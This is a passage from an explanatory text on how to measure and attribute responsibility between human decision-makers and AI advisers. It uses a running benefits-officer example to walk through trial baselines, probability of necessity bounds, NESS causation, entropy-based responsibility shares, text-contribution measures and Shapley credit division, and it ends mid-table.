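The result of the fund experiment changes even more when we account for what people would have chosen unaided. Good advice from the chatbot won over about two-thirds of those who would have chosen the worse fund, and bad advice won over a little under half of those who would have chosen the better one. The raw figures, a gain of 24 points from good advice and a loss of 29 from bad, make the chatbot seem better at misleading people than at helping them because 64% would have chosen the better fund unaided and only 36% the worse one.

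Greubel and colleagues found the same pattern when they split the investors by which fund was better for them. When the better fund had the lower management fee, 88% chose it without advice. The neutrally presented chatbot raised that share by only seven percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by 39 when it promoted the other. When the better fund had the higher management fee, only 28% chose it without advice. Good advice raised that to between 74% and 86%, depending on whether the chatbot was presented as a neutral adviser or as the bank's. An AI's measured contribution can therefore be small because its users are already good at the task.

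In the donation experiment, ChatGPT and the participants may have disagreed little to begin with. ChatGPT named a sum in only 64% of its conversations, and its average suggestion was not far from what people gave without advice. It affirmed what the person already planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

People may also defer to an AI more readily when they have little other information. The Dane County judge had a police account of the arrest and often heard from lawyers on both sides, while the investors had a confusing set of fees and a chatbot that could do the arithmetic. The systems also range from a points formula to several language models, none of them close to the best now available, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would change the officer's decisions.

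### What takes the AI's place

Taking the AI away always leaves the person with something else, even if only their own reading of the file. Greubel and colleagues tested several alternatives. Some investors chatted with another participant who earned a bonus if they chose a particular fund, again picked at random. A smaller group chatted with people who work as financial advisers, on the same terms. The chatbot's effect on the share of people choosing the better fund depends heavily on which of these groups it is compared with. The table combines the two versions of the chatbot:

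| Compared with | Chatbot promotes the better fund | Chatbot promotes the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | +24.9 points | −28.9 points |
| Advice from another participant | +8.5 points | −14.0 points |
| Advice from a financial adviser | +6.4 points | −3.6 points |

A human adviser with the same incentive would also have done most of what the chatbot did. The comparison with financial advisers rests on only 200 investors, though, and the 3.6 points could easily be due to chance. The top row is relevant to a regulator worried about customers who now get no advice at all. The bottom row is more relevant to a bank that is replacing its advisers with a chatbot. It shows almost no added harm from bad advice, because the human advisers were almost as effective at selling the wrong fund.

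The baseline can also be another AI. In BIT's taxi scenario, the chatbot that gave answers reduced the effect of a bad outcome by 22 points compared with no AI, but only by 15 compared with the chatbot that asked questions. An agency deciding whether to replace its current model with a newer one would need a comparison between the two models.

None of these trials assigned anyone to use a search engine, but groups that were supposed to have no help may have had some anyway. The Utah judges could look up criminal histories online whether or not they saw the formula's scores, which are based almost entirely on such records. When BIT asked participants whether they had used a search engine or other outside help, the answers differed noticeably between groups. A human baseline is also hard to control, since 36% of the people who chatted with a human in the donation experiment did not believe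 that they had.

The result also depends on whether the people in the comparison have used the AI before. Over the 11 weeks of the Nairobi trial, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering its alerts. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians in shadow mode. If Penda had then withdrawn the tool, these clinicians would probably have kept some of what they had learned, so comparing their work before and after the withdrawal would have understated the tool's contribution. Brief use may not have a lasting effect. When BIT took the chatbot away and gave everyone two new scenarios, it found no significant difference between people who had used the chatbot and people who had not.

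Learning can also distort a trial while it is running. A judge who sees the formula's recommendation in half of the cases may start to apply its logic to the other half, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume this did not happen. Penda avoided most of the problem by randomising clinicians instead of visits, though colleagues at the same clinic could still learn from each other. An agency that expects its officers to learn from a model should likewise randomise officers rather than cases, but it will need many of them, because a few unusually strict officers in one group could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

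Whichever baseline the agency chooses, the result is an average, so it would not show whether the model had changed any particular claimant's decision.

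## Can a single decision be traced to the AI?

A claimant may want to know whether she lost because of the AI. The usual way to find out is to apply what lawyers call the but-for test and ask whether the decision would have been different without the AI. Beckers (2020) notes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that many legal texts still officially endorse this test, though he calls it "painfully inadequate" as a general definition of causation.

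Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use a version of the test to attribute responsibility between people and AI. They call a bad outcome inevitable if it would also have happened had people decided alone, and avoidable if it would not. The officer in the running example made 13 wrong decisions out of 100, and her first judgement was wrong in all 13. If her first judgements show what she would have decided alone, all 13 mistakes were inevitable in this sense, including the 10 in which the AI had recommended the same wrong answer.

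The test is easy to apply here because the example includes a first judgement for every claim. Most offices have no such record, so an investigator can't know what the officer would have decided without the AI and can only estimate how likely it is that the decision depended on the AI.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both occurred. In the claimant's case, this is the probability that the officer would have decided differently without the AI's recommendation, given that the officer saw it and decided in line with it.

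Consider again the agency's trial, in which decisions matched the AI's recommendation 92% of the time when officers saw it and 80% of the time when they did not. The trial does not give an exact probability of necessity, but it does give limits:

lower bound = (92 − 80) / 92 = 13%

upper bound = (100 − 80) / 92 = 22%

To see where these come from, sort 100 claims by what the officers would do in each condition. Many combinations fit the trial, and these are the two extremes:

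| What the officers would do | Fewest decisions depend on the AI | Most decisions depend on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Match the AI whether or not they see its recommendation | 80 | 72 |
| Match it only if they see the recommendation | 12 | 20 |
| Match it only if they do not see the recommendation | 0 | 8 |
| Match it in neither case | 8 | 0 |

In both columns, 92 decisions match when officers see the recommendation and 80 match when they don't. But 12 of the 92 depend on the AI in one column and 20 in the other. The number cannot exceed 20, because only 20 decisions would have failed to match without the AI. (If fewer than 20 decisions matched with the AI, that number would be the limit instead.)

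The answer is exactly 13% if a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the choice it recommends, an assumption known as monotonicity. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) explain in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that, under this assumption, people may ignore or follow a recommendation, but they never do the opposite or abandon their own choice merely because they received some recommendation. They find the excluded behaviour hard to justify rationally unless, for example, the recommendations are badly designed or the person has an incentive to work against them.

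A language model can violate monotonicity more easily because it gives reasons. An officer inclined to refuse a claim may read a weak argument for refusal and begin to doubt her own view. In the study of moral advice described earlier, absurd reasons may have put people off a recommendation in this way.

No trial can confirm monotonicity, because the agency sees only one decision on each claim. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) similarly objects that judging treatments by what would have happened to each patient otherwise often requires assumptions that are untestable in principle. Researchers still use such assumptions because they allow exact answers. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) relies on a form of monotonicity to estimate how often people who would have been right on their own go wrong with a decision aid. In data from two experiments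 with people, it found a trade-off between this kind of harm and accuracy.

The bounds for the officers are fairly narrow because they agreed with the AI so often to begin with. In the Utah bail trial, agreement with the formula rose from 42% to 48%, so the probability that a matching decision depended on the formula is between about 13% and 100%. Among the investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, 66% chose that fund, compared with 36% of those without advice. If an investor with this chatbot chose the worse fund, the probability that they did so because of the chatbot is between about 45% and 97%.

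Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more probable than not, so a claimant would want a probability of necessity above 50%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether the suspected cause more than doubled the risk, because the probability of necessity must then be above 50%. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) describes a trial in which 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it. Someone who took aspirin and recovered can be at least 60% sure that the aspirin was necessary.

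An AI adviser will rarely pass this test. If officers who see the recommendation follow it 92% of the time, the AI passes only if officers who don't see it make the same choice less than 46% of the time. A competent officer choosing between two options will usually agree with a competent AI more often than that. But failing the test does not show that the AI probably made no difference. Dawid and colleagues point out that the true probability of causation may be above 50% even when the risk has not doubled. This may be the case for the Utah defendants and the investors, but not for the officers, where the upper bound is 22%.

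These figures also apply only to the system tested in the trial. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people's response to a recommendation depends on how the system makes recommendations overall, so advice to hire someone may carry less weight if the system recommends hiring everybody. An agency that switched to a model recommending refusal much more often would need a new trial.

### When officers choose whether to ask

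Outside a trial, the officer may consult the model only when she is unsure. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how misleading trial figures can be when people choose for themselves. A man chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of only 12.5% (2/16). Outside the trial, half of the patients chose the drug. Of those who chose it, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who did not.

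Combining the two sets of figures changes the probability that the drug was necessary for the man's death to 100%. The trial shows that 14 in 1,000 of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. Outside the trial, half the patients avoided the drug and 28 in 1,000 of them died, which is 14 in 1,000 of all patients. Those deaths account for every death that would happen without the drug, so none of the patients who chose it would have died without it.

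If officers consult an AI mainly about claims on which they are torn, their decisions on those claims would probably depend on its advice more often than decisions in a trial that covered every claim. Records of ordinary use are not enough by themselves either. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) shows that an analysis can be entirely wrong if it leaves out factors that affect both who is exposed to a cause and what happens to them. An agency would therefore need both a trial and a record of when officers consult the AI.

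### What a first judgement adds

The range of 13% to 22% applies when the investigator knows nothing else about a matching decision. More information about the claim can change the range a great deal. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, study a method that calculates bounds separately for groups of similar cases and then combines them. They prove that the combined bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

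Suppose every officer in the trial writes down a first judgement before chance determines who sees the recommendation. The officers who don't see it simply take a second look at the file, and a few of them change their minds:

| First judgement | Final decision matches the AI, recommendation hidden | Final decision matches the AI, recommendation shown | Probability that a matching decision depended on the AI |
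|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI (80 claims) | 76 | 80 | 5% |
| Disagreed with the AI (20 claims) | 4 | 12 | 67–100% |
| All 100 claims | 80 | 92 | 13–17% |

The overall range is only a little narrower than before, but the officer's first judgement greatly changes the probability for individual claimants. If the officer meant to approve a claim but refused it after reading the AI's advice, the claimant more likely than not lost because of the AI. If the officer meant to refuse from the start, that probability is only 5%.

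According to *Causes of Effects* (2021), this way of narrowing the bounds requires information that the AI could not have affected. The officer's first judgement qualifies if she writes it down before she opens the chat. Her explanation afterwards does not, because the AI may have influenced how she remembers her reasoning. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* adds that data on the steps between cause and effect can also narrow the bounds, though this requires a different calculation. One such step might be whether the officer reopened the file after reading the advice. Sometimes a timestamp is enough, since an officer who signed the refusal before the model replied cannot have been following its advice.

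Without such information, even the direction of the average effect can mislead about whether the AI is to blame for a particular refusal. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, an office handles 50 simple claims and 50 complicated ones. With the AI, officers refuse 20 simple claims and 5 complicated ones. Without it, they would refuse 5 simple claims and 40 complicated ones. The AI reduces total refusals from 45 to 25, but at least 15 of the 20 simple claims refused with the AI, or 60% of all 25 refusals, would have succeeded without it.

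### When either would have been enough

Suppose the officer and the AI agreed on a claim from the start. She would have refused it because of a missing form, and the AI also recommended refusal. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough to produce the same decision. By the but-for test, the AI contributed nothing. But if she would have followed the AI had she overlooked the missing form, then the form made no difference either, and the refusal seems to have had no cause.

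The result depends partly on the baseline. The officer would have refused the claim if the AI had made no recommendation, but she might have looked again if it had recommended approval. The choice of baseline matters most for the 10 claims that she and the AI both got wrong. She would have made the same mistakes without the AI, but correct advice might have changed her mind. She switched in 12 of the 15 cases where she was wrong and the AI was right. At that rate, correct advice would have fixed eight of the 10 mistakes, although she may have been surer of herself on those claims.

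Legal scholars have proposed a different test for such cases, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) credits Hart and Honoré with first describing the test and Wright with working it out in detail. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) applies it to two assassins whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at exactly the same moment. Neither assassin could have prevented the death by holding fire, but both shots count as causes because each was sufficient for it.

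The officer's case works in the same way. One set of conditions sufficient for the refusal contains the AI's recommendation and her readiness to follow it unless she finds a reason not to. Without the recommendation, that set would no longer be sufficient. Another sufficient set contains the missing form and the rule that incomplete claims fail. The recommendation and the missing form are therefore both causes of the refusal.

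Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". In one of his examples, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. The poison and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, so the test appears to count Claire's poison as a cause. Wright answers that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the set was sufficient without that condition, because Pamela would die either way. The same dispute could arise if an officer refused a claim before reading the AI's matching advice. Beckers (2020) tries to resolve such cases by combining the NESS test with a weaker version of the requirement that a cause must make a difference.

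### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern start from a structural causal model, which lists the relevant facts as variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. In their approach, a fact can be a cause even if changing it alone would have made no difference, as long as it would have made a difference after some other changes. (Further conditions exclude cases like the poisoned tea.) The degree of responsibility measures how many other changes that takes:

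degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

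To apply this to a refusal that the officer and the AI both favoured, an analyst has to know how she combines the AI's view with her own:

| How the officer decides | AI's degree | Degree of the officer's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses if either she or the AI favours refusal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Refuses only if both favour refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the AI | 1 | 0 |
| Follows her own judgement | 0 | 1 |

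The file looks the same in all four cases, since the AI recommended refusal, the officer favoured it and the claim failed. Her other decisions provide some evidence. In the running example, she gave up six approvals and six refusals after the AI disagreed with her, and she kept her own view on eight other claims. None of the four rules fits all of these decisions. She seems to follow the AI on some claims and her own judgment on others, and when the two agree, the decision doesn't show which she followed. Assigning a degree of 1/2 to an overdetermined refusal assumes a rule that her decisions contradict.

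The degree also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose the AI gives three reasons for refusal and the officer gives one, and any of the four would have been enough on its own. If the analyst's model treats the AI's answer as one variable, the officer's reason has a degree of 1/2. If it lists the AI's reasons separately, three changes are needed before hers becomes decisive, and its degree falls to 1/4. Halpern describes a similar problem with two voters who control blocks of eight and three votes and support the same candidate. The voter with three votes has a degree of 0 if the larger block must vote together, but 1/2 if it can split. He considers it an advantage of the definition that people have to argue openly about which model fits the facts. But an agency and a claimant could each defend a different model of the same refusal, and the formula would not settle which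 was right.

Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative, which would reduce each voter's degree in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32.

The degrees also don't add up to one. They total almost 2 in the 11–0 election, 6 in the 6–5 election, and 2 for an officer who refuses only when the AI agrees. Probabilities of necessity need not add up to one either. Dawid and colleagues give the example of a man with lung cancer who smoked and lived beside a busy road. Both may have been necessary for his illness. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A degree of 1/2 for the AI means that one other fact would have had to change before its recommendation became decisive, and is no reason to assign the AI half of the refusal.

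## Can information theory separate the person's part from the machine's?

Douer and Meyer's responsibility model produces shares that add up to one, which would be easier to use than degrees of responsibility. The person's share is the part of the outcome that stays unpredictable to someone who knows everything the machine produced, and the machine's share is the rest.

The model takes its measure of unpredictability, entropy, from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before you find it out, usually counted in bits. If an officer approves half of her claims, anyone guessing her next decision faces one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin. If she approves 90 in every 100, the guess is much easier and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the guesser has learned something else, such as what the AI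 recommended. Douer and Meyer divide one by the other:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the entropy of the decision, and H(Z|Y) is its entropy once the output is known. The share runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the machine's output completely determines the decision, as with an operator who authorises a weapon to fire every time a light goes on. At 1, knowing the output does not help predict the decision.

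In the running example, the officer approves 50 claims and refuses 50, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who knows the AI's recommendation can predict her decision correctly 92% of the time, whichever way the recommendation goes:

H(Z|Y) = −0.92 log₂ 0.92 − 0.08 log₂ 0.08 = 0.40

The human share is therefore 0.40 and the machine's is 0.60. The officer's share is this large even though she departs from the AI on only eight claims in 100, because a guesser who knows that she will depart eight times does not know on which claims, and that leaves a good deal of uncertainty about her decisions.

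The ratio also accounts for agreement that would be expected by chance. Suppose the AI recommended approving 90 claims and refusing 10, and the officer overruled four recommendations of each kind. She would agree with it 92% of the time, but her share would be 0.71, because anyone could have guessed most of her decisions without knowing the recommendations.

### An operator with the final word

Douer and Meyer apply the ratio to a weapon that detects and classifies objects by itself but leaves the decision to fire to an operator, who can always overrule it. In their main calculation, one object in five is a real target. The operator and the machine each observe a different property of the object, and the operator combines the two sources of information perfectly.

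The operator's share depends mostly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. When they are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor, since the operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine. An operator can therefore make the final decision on every shot and still add very little to what the machine has determined.

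The share is the same whether the operator must authorise each shot or the weapon fires unless the operator objects. In policy debates, people treat these as quite different arrangements. The shares are equal only because the model does not include time. An operator with two seconds to object is in a worse position than one whose weapon cannot fire until they approve.

These figures come from calculations about an ideal operator, so they show what would follow from the assumptions and not how real operators behave.

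### Ninety students and a coloured light

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students in Tel Aviv. Each student played a factory inspector and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a light that turned red for defective and green for intact. The researchers made the rectangles hard enough to tell apart that a student working alone should be right about 69% of the time (weak) or 87% (good), and they gave the lights the same two levels of accuracy.

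The first experiment had 60 students. In the second, 30 students with the hard version of the task used two sensitive lights, one of which was so cautious about missing defects that it also turned red for 65% of the intact items. Students made 100 decisions with each light, and the last 50 counted. The table gives the human share that the model predicted, the share calculated from the students' choices, and how responsible they felt on a scale from 1 to 7:

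| Student | Light | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. That is impressive, but a correlation can be high even when predictions are too low, and the model underestimated the human share by about 30 points for weak students with a good light. These students overrated their own eyesight, and their extra share made the inspection worse. They were worse at spotting defects than the light alone, so they would have done better to copy it.

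The students' sense of responsibility also followed the measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94. It seemed to depend more on how good they thought the light was than on how much they had contributed. Most of the students were studying engineering, and they learned after every item whether they had been right. A benefits officer seldom gets such feedback, so her sense of her own part may be less accurate.

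### Credit for advice that nobody read

If the officer had ignored the AI entirely, her first judgements would have stood. Since those judgements matched the AI's advice 80% of the time, the conditional entropy would be 0.72, and the machine would still get a share of 0.28 for advice that had no effect on her.

This happens because the ratio measures how well the recommendation predicts the decision, and two competent judges of the same claims will predict each other. With a single recommendation and a single decision, the machine's share is Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of association. The problem grows as the officer and the AI become more competent. If half of all claims deserve approval, and the officer and the AI are each right 95% of the time with unrelated errors, they will agree on about 90% of claims. The machine's share would then be about 0.55 even if she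 never looked at its advice.

The same problem affects the experiments. Under the model's own assumptions, a good student who never glanced at the good light would have had a human share of about 77%, not 100%. The measured share was 60%, so more than half of the 40 points credited to the light could have arisen even if the student had ignored it. For weak students with the good light, the share without looking would have been about 94%, so most of the credit seems to reflect the light's influence.

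An agency could correct for this by also calculating the machine's share on claims where officers don't see the recommendation, as in the trials that take the AI away. In the running example, the correction would leave 0.32 of the original 0.60.

Advice can also predict a decision because the person influenced the machine. If a model's advice drifts toward what the person has typed, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the decision becomes easier to predict from the advice, and the machine's measured share rises.

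The human share has a similar weakness. A colleague who copied the AI's recommendation on every claim and then reversed eight of them at random, four approvals and four refusals, would have a human share of 0.40. The officer has the same share, but she went against the AI on eight claims because she had a view of her own. The colleague would get about 79 claims right on average, compared with the officer's 87. Another colleague who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended would have a share of zero, as would one who always followed it, because in both cases the recommendation determines the decision.

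Douer and Meyer reasonably reply that their model describes human involvement "given the properties of the situation", and they offer it mainly for comparing system designs. For a designer, it matters that the AI's output predicts most of what the officer will decide, whether or not she reads it, because this limits how much she can add. The predicted shares also assume a rational person who knows how accurate the machine is and so would not reverse decisions at random. But the reply is less convincing for shares measured from real decisions, which include people's mistakes and whims. The weak students' share was 46% partly because they overruled a light that performed better than they did.

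### What the model assumes about the machine

Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the machine each behave stably over time, and that a long enough record is representative of both. This assumption fails if an officer learns from the AI or tires in the afternoon. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles.

In the weapons example and the experiments, the person and the machine are also assumed to have different information. But a benefits officer and a language model may read the same file. The general version of the formula counts everything the machine took in, as well as its recommendation, as part of its output Y. If Y includes the whole file and the officer decides strictly on the file, her decision is perfectly predictable from Y, and her share would be zero even if she had never opened the chat with the model.

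Unlike a red or green light, a language model may never give the same answer twice. If an analyst treats 100 different answers as separate outputs, each is paired with only one decision. Knowing the output then leaves no uncertainty about the decision in the data, so the human share is again zero. Reducing each answer to "approve" or "refuse" avoids this but discards the model's reasons. If the officer went against the model on eight claims because it had argued them badly, some of the 0.40 that the simplified calculation attributes to her is due to the quality of the model's arguments.

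### A single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use the case to ask when people should be held responsible for ignoring a machine. The ratio of entropies works for a series of past decisions but not for a single one, because entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and a single decision has only one outcome.

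They propose two other measures for single events. One compares three estimates of the probability that an alarm is real: an estimate from the machine's output alone, one from the person's own observation alone, and one that combines them. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger the human share:

human share = distance from combined to machine's / (distance from combined to machine's + distance from combined to person's)

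In their worked example, one case in five is real. The alarm sounds, which by itself would make the probability that this case is real 72%. What the operator sees would by itself make it 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, much closer to the operator's estimate, and the human share is 79% even though the machine is generally more accurate than the operator.

The other measure rates how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected payoff with that of the best available action. If the operator dismisses the alarm and it turns out to be real, the decision still gets the top rating of 1, because dismissal was the better choice on the evidence and is wrong only 8% of the time.

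Both measures give more information about the evidence than about the operator. The 79% is what a rational person's observation should have contributed, and an operator who saw the same thing but dismissed the alarm out of habit would get the same figure. The reasonableness rating also depends on the units of the payoffs, because the formula raises the constant *e* to the power of each one. In the example, acting on the alarm rates almost zero, but it would rate 0.20 if all the payoffs were a tenth as large, even though the choice would be the same.

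Many decisions develop gradually as new information comes in. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, model these decisions using causation strength and drop the requirement that conditions stay the same. They find that a machine has much influence on people only if it is very sensitive, and that even then it is unlikely to change a highly skilled person's initial view. Small changes in the person's ability, for instance from fatigue, can sharply alter the machine's influence, which they call a "Responsibility Cliff". If this holds outside the model, averaging an officer's share over a day could hide the fact that she judged the claims in the morning but the AI judged them in the afternoon.

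### Measuring contributions to text

Researchers have begun to apply information theory to what people and language models write together. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) examines stories that a person and a model take turns writing. It measures each turn's novelty (how far it departs from a baseline) and resonance (how long its new elements stay active in the story). It found that the two sides had unequal agency, and the title of a later paper, *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026), describes the division of labour. The same approach could show whether the resignation stayed central to the officer's chat after the model raised it, but not whether it changed her decision.

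Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, put a number on the person's part in a finished text. Their measure works in the opposite direction from Douer and Meyer's. It starts with what the person typed and calculates how much of the output this explains. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and the less probable the piece, the greater its surprisal. Adding these up gives the surprisal of the whole text, which Xie and colleagues calculate with and without the person's prompt:

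human contribution = 1 − (surprisal with the prompt / surprisal without it)

If a letter has a surprisal of 200 without the prompt and 50 with it, the human contribution is 75%.

Xie and colleagues tested this on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. Models wrote these texts from inputs ranging from a full draft to just a title or subject, and the scores fell as the inputs became less detailed. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the measure 96% of the time about which text contained more human contribution. The test was fairly easy, though, because it left out pairs with scores within 0.1 of each other. Xie and colleagues also warn against equating the information a person supplies with creativity or authorship.

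The difference matters for a refusal letter. Suppose the officer types in the claim number, the employer's name and six dates, and asks the model to decide the claim and write to the claimant. The letter repeats these details, which the model could easily copy from her prompt but could hardly have guessed without it, so she would get a lot of credit for them. The statement that the claimant left voluntarily came from the model and decides the case, but it might add little to the total because it is such a common phrase.

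Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, confirmed this weakness by having models copy meaningless codes from a prompt into their articles. The same article could then score as mostly human or mostly machine-written, depending on whether the prompt used for scoring included the codes. A reviewer who wanted to look diligent could exploit this. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method using only the record of a prompt and an output can guarantee an accurate score for a particular text, because that record doesn't show whether the person wrote the prompt or pasted it from another AI.

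Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to the baseline used by Xie and colleagues, who compare the prompt with no prompt at all. Even a user who makes little effort has to tell the model what to write, so Sharma and colleagues compare a document with what a model would write from the task description alone. They extract the document's content, such as its individual claims, and have a model rebuild the document from less and less of it. The score is the fraction of content they must remove before the rebuilt version is no more surprising than one based on the task description. In tests on news articles, peer reviews and essays, the method separated documents built on human ideas from those a model had produced from a generic request, and paraphrasing made little difference.

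For a benefits decision, the score would depend on whether the task description includes the claimant's file. If the description omits the file, facts that the officer copied from it could count as her contribution. If the description includes the file, the model has access to the resignation letter, so an officer who had found the letter first and refused the claim because of it would get no credit for the reason.

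## Can credit for a joint decision be divided between the person and the AI?

With the AI's help, the officer in the running example decides 87 of the 100 claims correctly. Her first judgements were right on 75 and the AI's recommendations on 85. A coin toss would get about 50 right. The agency might want to know how much of the 37-claim improvement over a coin toss is due to the officer and how much to the AI.

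Credit can't be divided simply by counting what each would achieve alone. The officer would beat the coin by 25 claims and the AI by 35, a total of 60, but together they beat it by only 37. The two gains overlap because the officer and the AI would often get the same claims right.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing a joint gain when contributions overlap. It imagines the parties joining one at a time and credits each with what it adds on arrival. Since this depends on who is already there, the rule takes the average over all possible orders. With two parties there are only two orders:

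| | Officer adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins first | 25 | 12 |
| AI joins first | 2 | 35 |
| Average | 13.5 | 23.5 |

The AI receives 23.5 of the 37 claims gained, or 64%. As a formula, with v standing for the number of correct decisions:

AI's credit = ½ [v(AI) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(officer)] = ½ (85 − 50) + ½ (87 − 75) = 23.5

For any number of parties n, the credit of party i is:

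φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

### Four axioms

People use this rule rather than another average because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the total gain, as 23.5 and 13.5 add up to 37. Symmetry means that two parties that would add the same amount to every group receive the same credit. Nullity means that a party that never adds anything receives no credit. Additivity means that if the agency splits the work into parts and divides the credit for each part, each party's credits for the parts add up to its credit for the whole.

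Additivity allows the agency to see where the credits come from:

| | Coin | Officer alone | AI alone | Both | Officer's credit | AI's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start (80) | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Officer switched (12) | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| Officer held (8) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| All claims (100) | 50 | 75 | 85 | 87 | 13.5 | 23.5 |

Most of the AI's credit, 15 of the 23.5 points, comes from claims where it changed nothing. The officer loses three points on the 12 claims where she took good advice, because she would have got them all wrong alone. She would still lose them if she reopened each file and confirmed that the AI was right.

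### Other ways to divide the same result

A coin toss is only one possible baseline. The agency could instead assume that without the officer and the AI nobody would decide the claims, so the number of correct decisions would be zero. The AI then receives credit for 48.5 correct decisions and the officer for 38.5, and the AI's share falls to 56%. The shares are closer together because the two now split evenly the credit for the 50 claims that a coin would have got right.

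A more demanding baseline can push the AI's share above 100%. If a simple checklist could decide 80 claims correctly, the officer and the AI together would add only seven correct decisions. The AI would be credited with 8.5 and the officer with −1.5, so the AI's share would be 121%.

Leave-one-out credit avoids the baseline by starting with the pair and removing each party in turn. Removing the AI lowers the number of correct decisions from 87 to 75, a loss of 12, and removing the officer lowers it to 85, a loss of two. Dividing credit in proportion to these losses gives the AI 86%. But the losses add up to only 14 of the 37 claims gained. Removing either party makes no difference on the 70 claims that both would have got right, so neither gets credit for those. The but-for test has the same difficulty with overdetermination.

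The agency could also divide the credit by the order of events. The officer formed her judgement first, so she would get credit for all 25 claims she gained over the coin, and the AI would get credit for only the 12 it added.

| Rule | Officer's credit | AI's credit | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 25 | 12 | 32% |
| Shapley value, nothing decided without them | 38.5 | 48.5 | 56% |
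| Shapley value, coin-toss baseline | 13.5 | 23.5 | 64% |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 12 | 86% |

Each row uses the same 100 decisions. Credit by order of events breaks the symmetry axiom, because a party can get less credit for joining later. It is a reasonable choice for an agency that already employs the officer and is deciding whether to pay for the AI, though it may seem unfair to the AI.

All four rules also treat the officer's first judgements as what she would have decided alone, and assume that the AI would have made the same recommendations without her. The second assumption is harder to defend for a conversation, because the model produces no output until somebody writes to it.

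### Credit for accuracy is not influence

An AI can receive credit for correct decisions that it did not influence. Suppose the officer had the same first judgements and the AI made the same recommendations, but she used them differently. The agency could compare her with someone who copies every recommendation, someone who never reads them, and the colleague from earlier who also switches on 12 claims, but wrongly on five of them:

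| What the officer does with the advice | Decisions the AI changes | Correct decisions | Officer's credit | AI's credit | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
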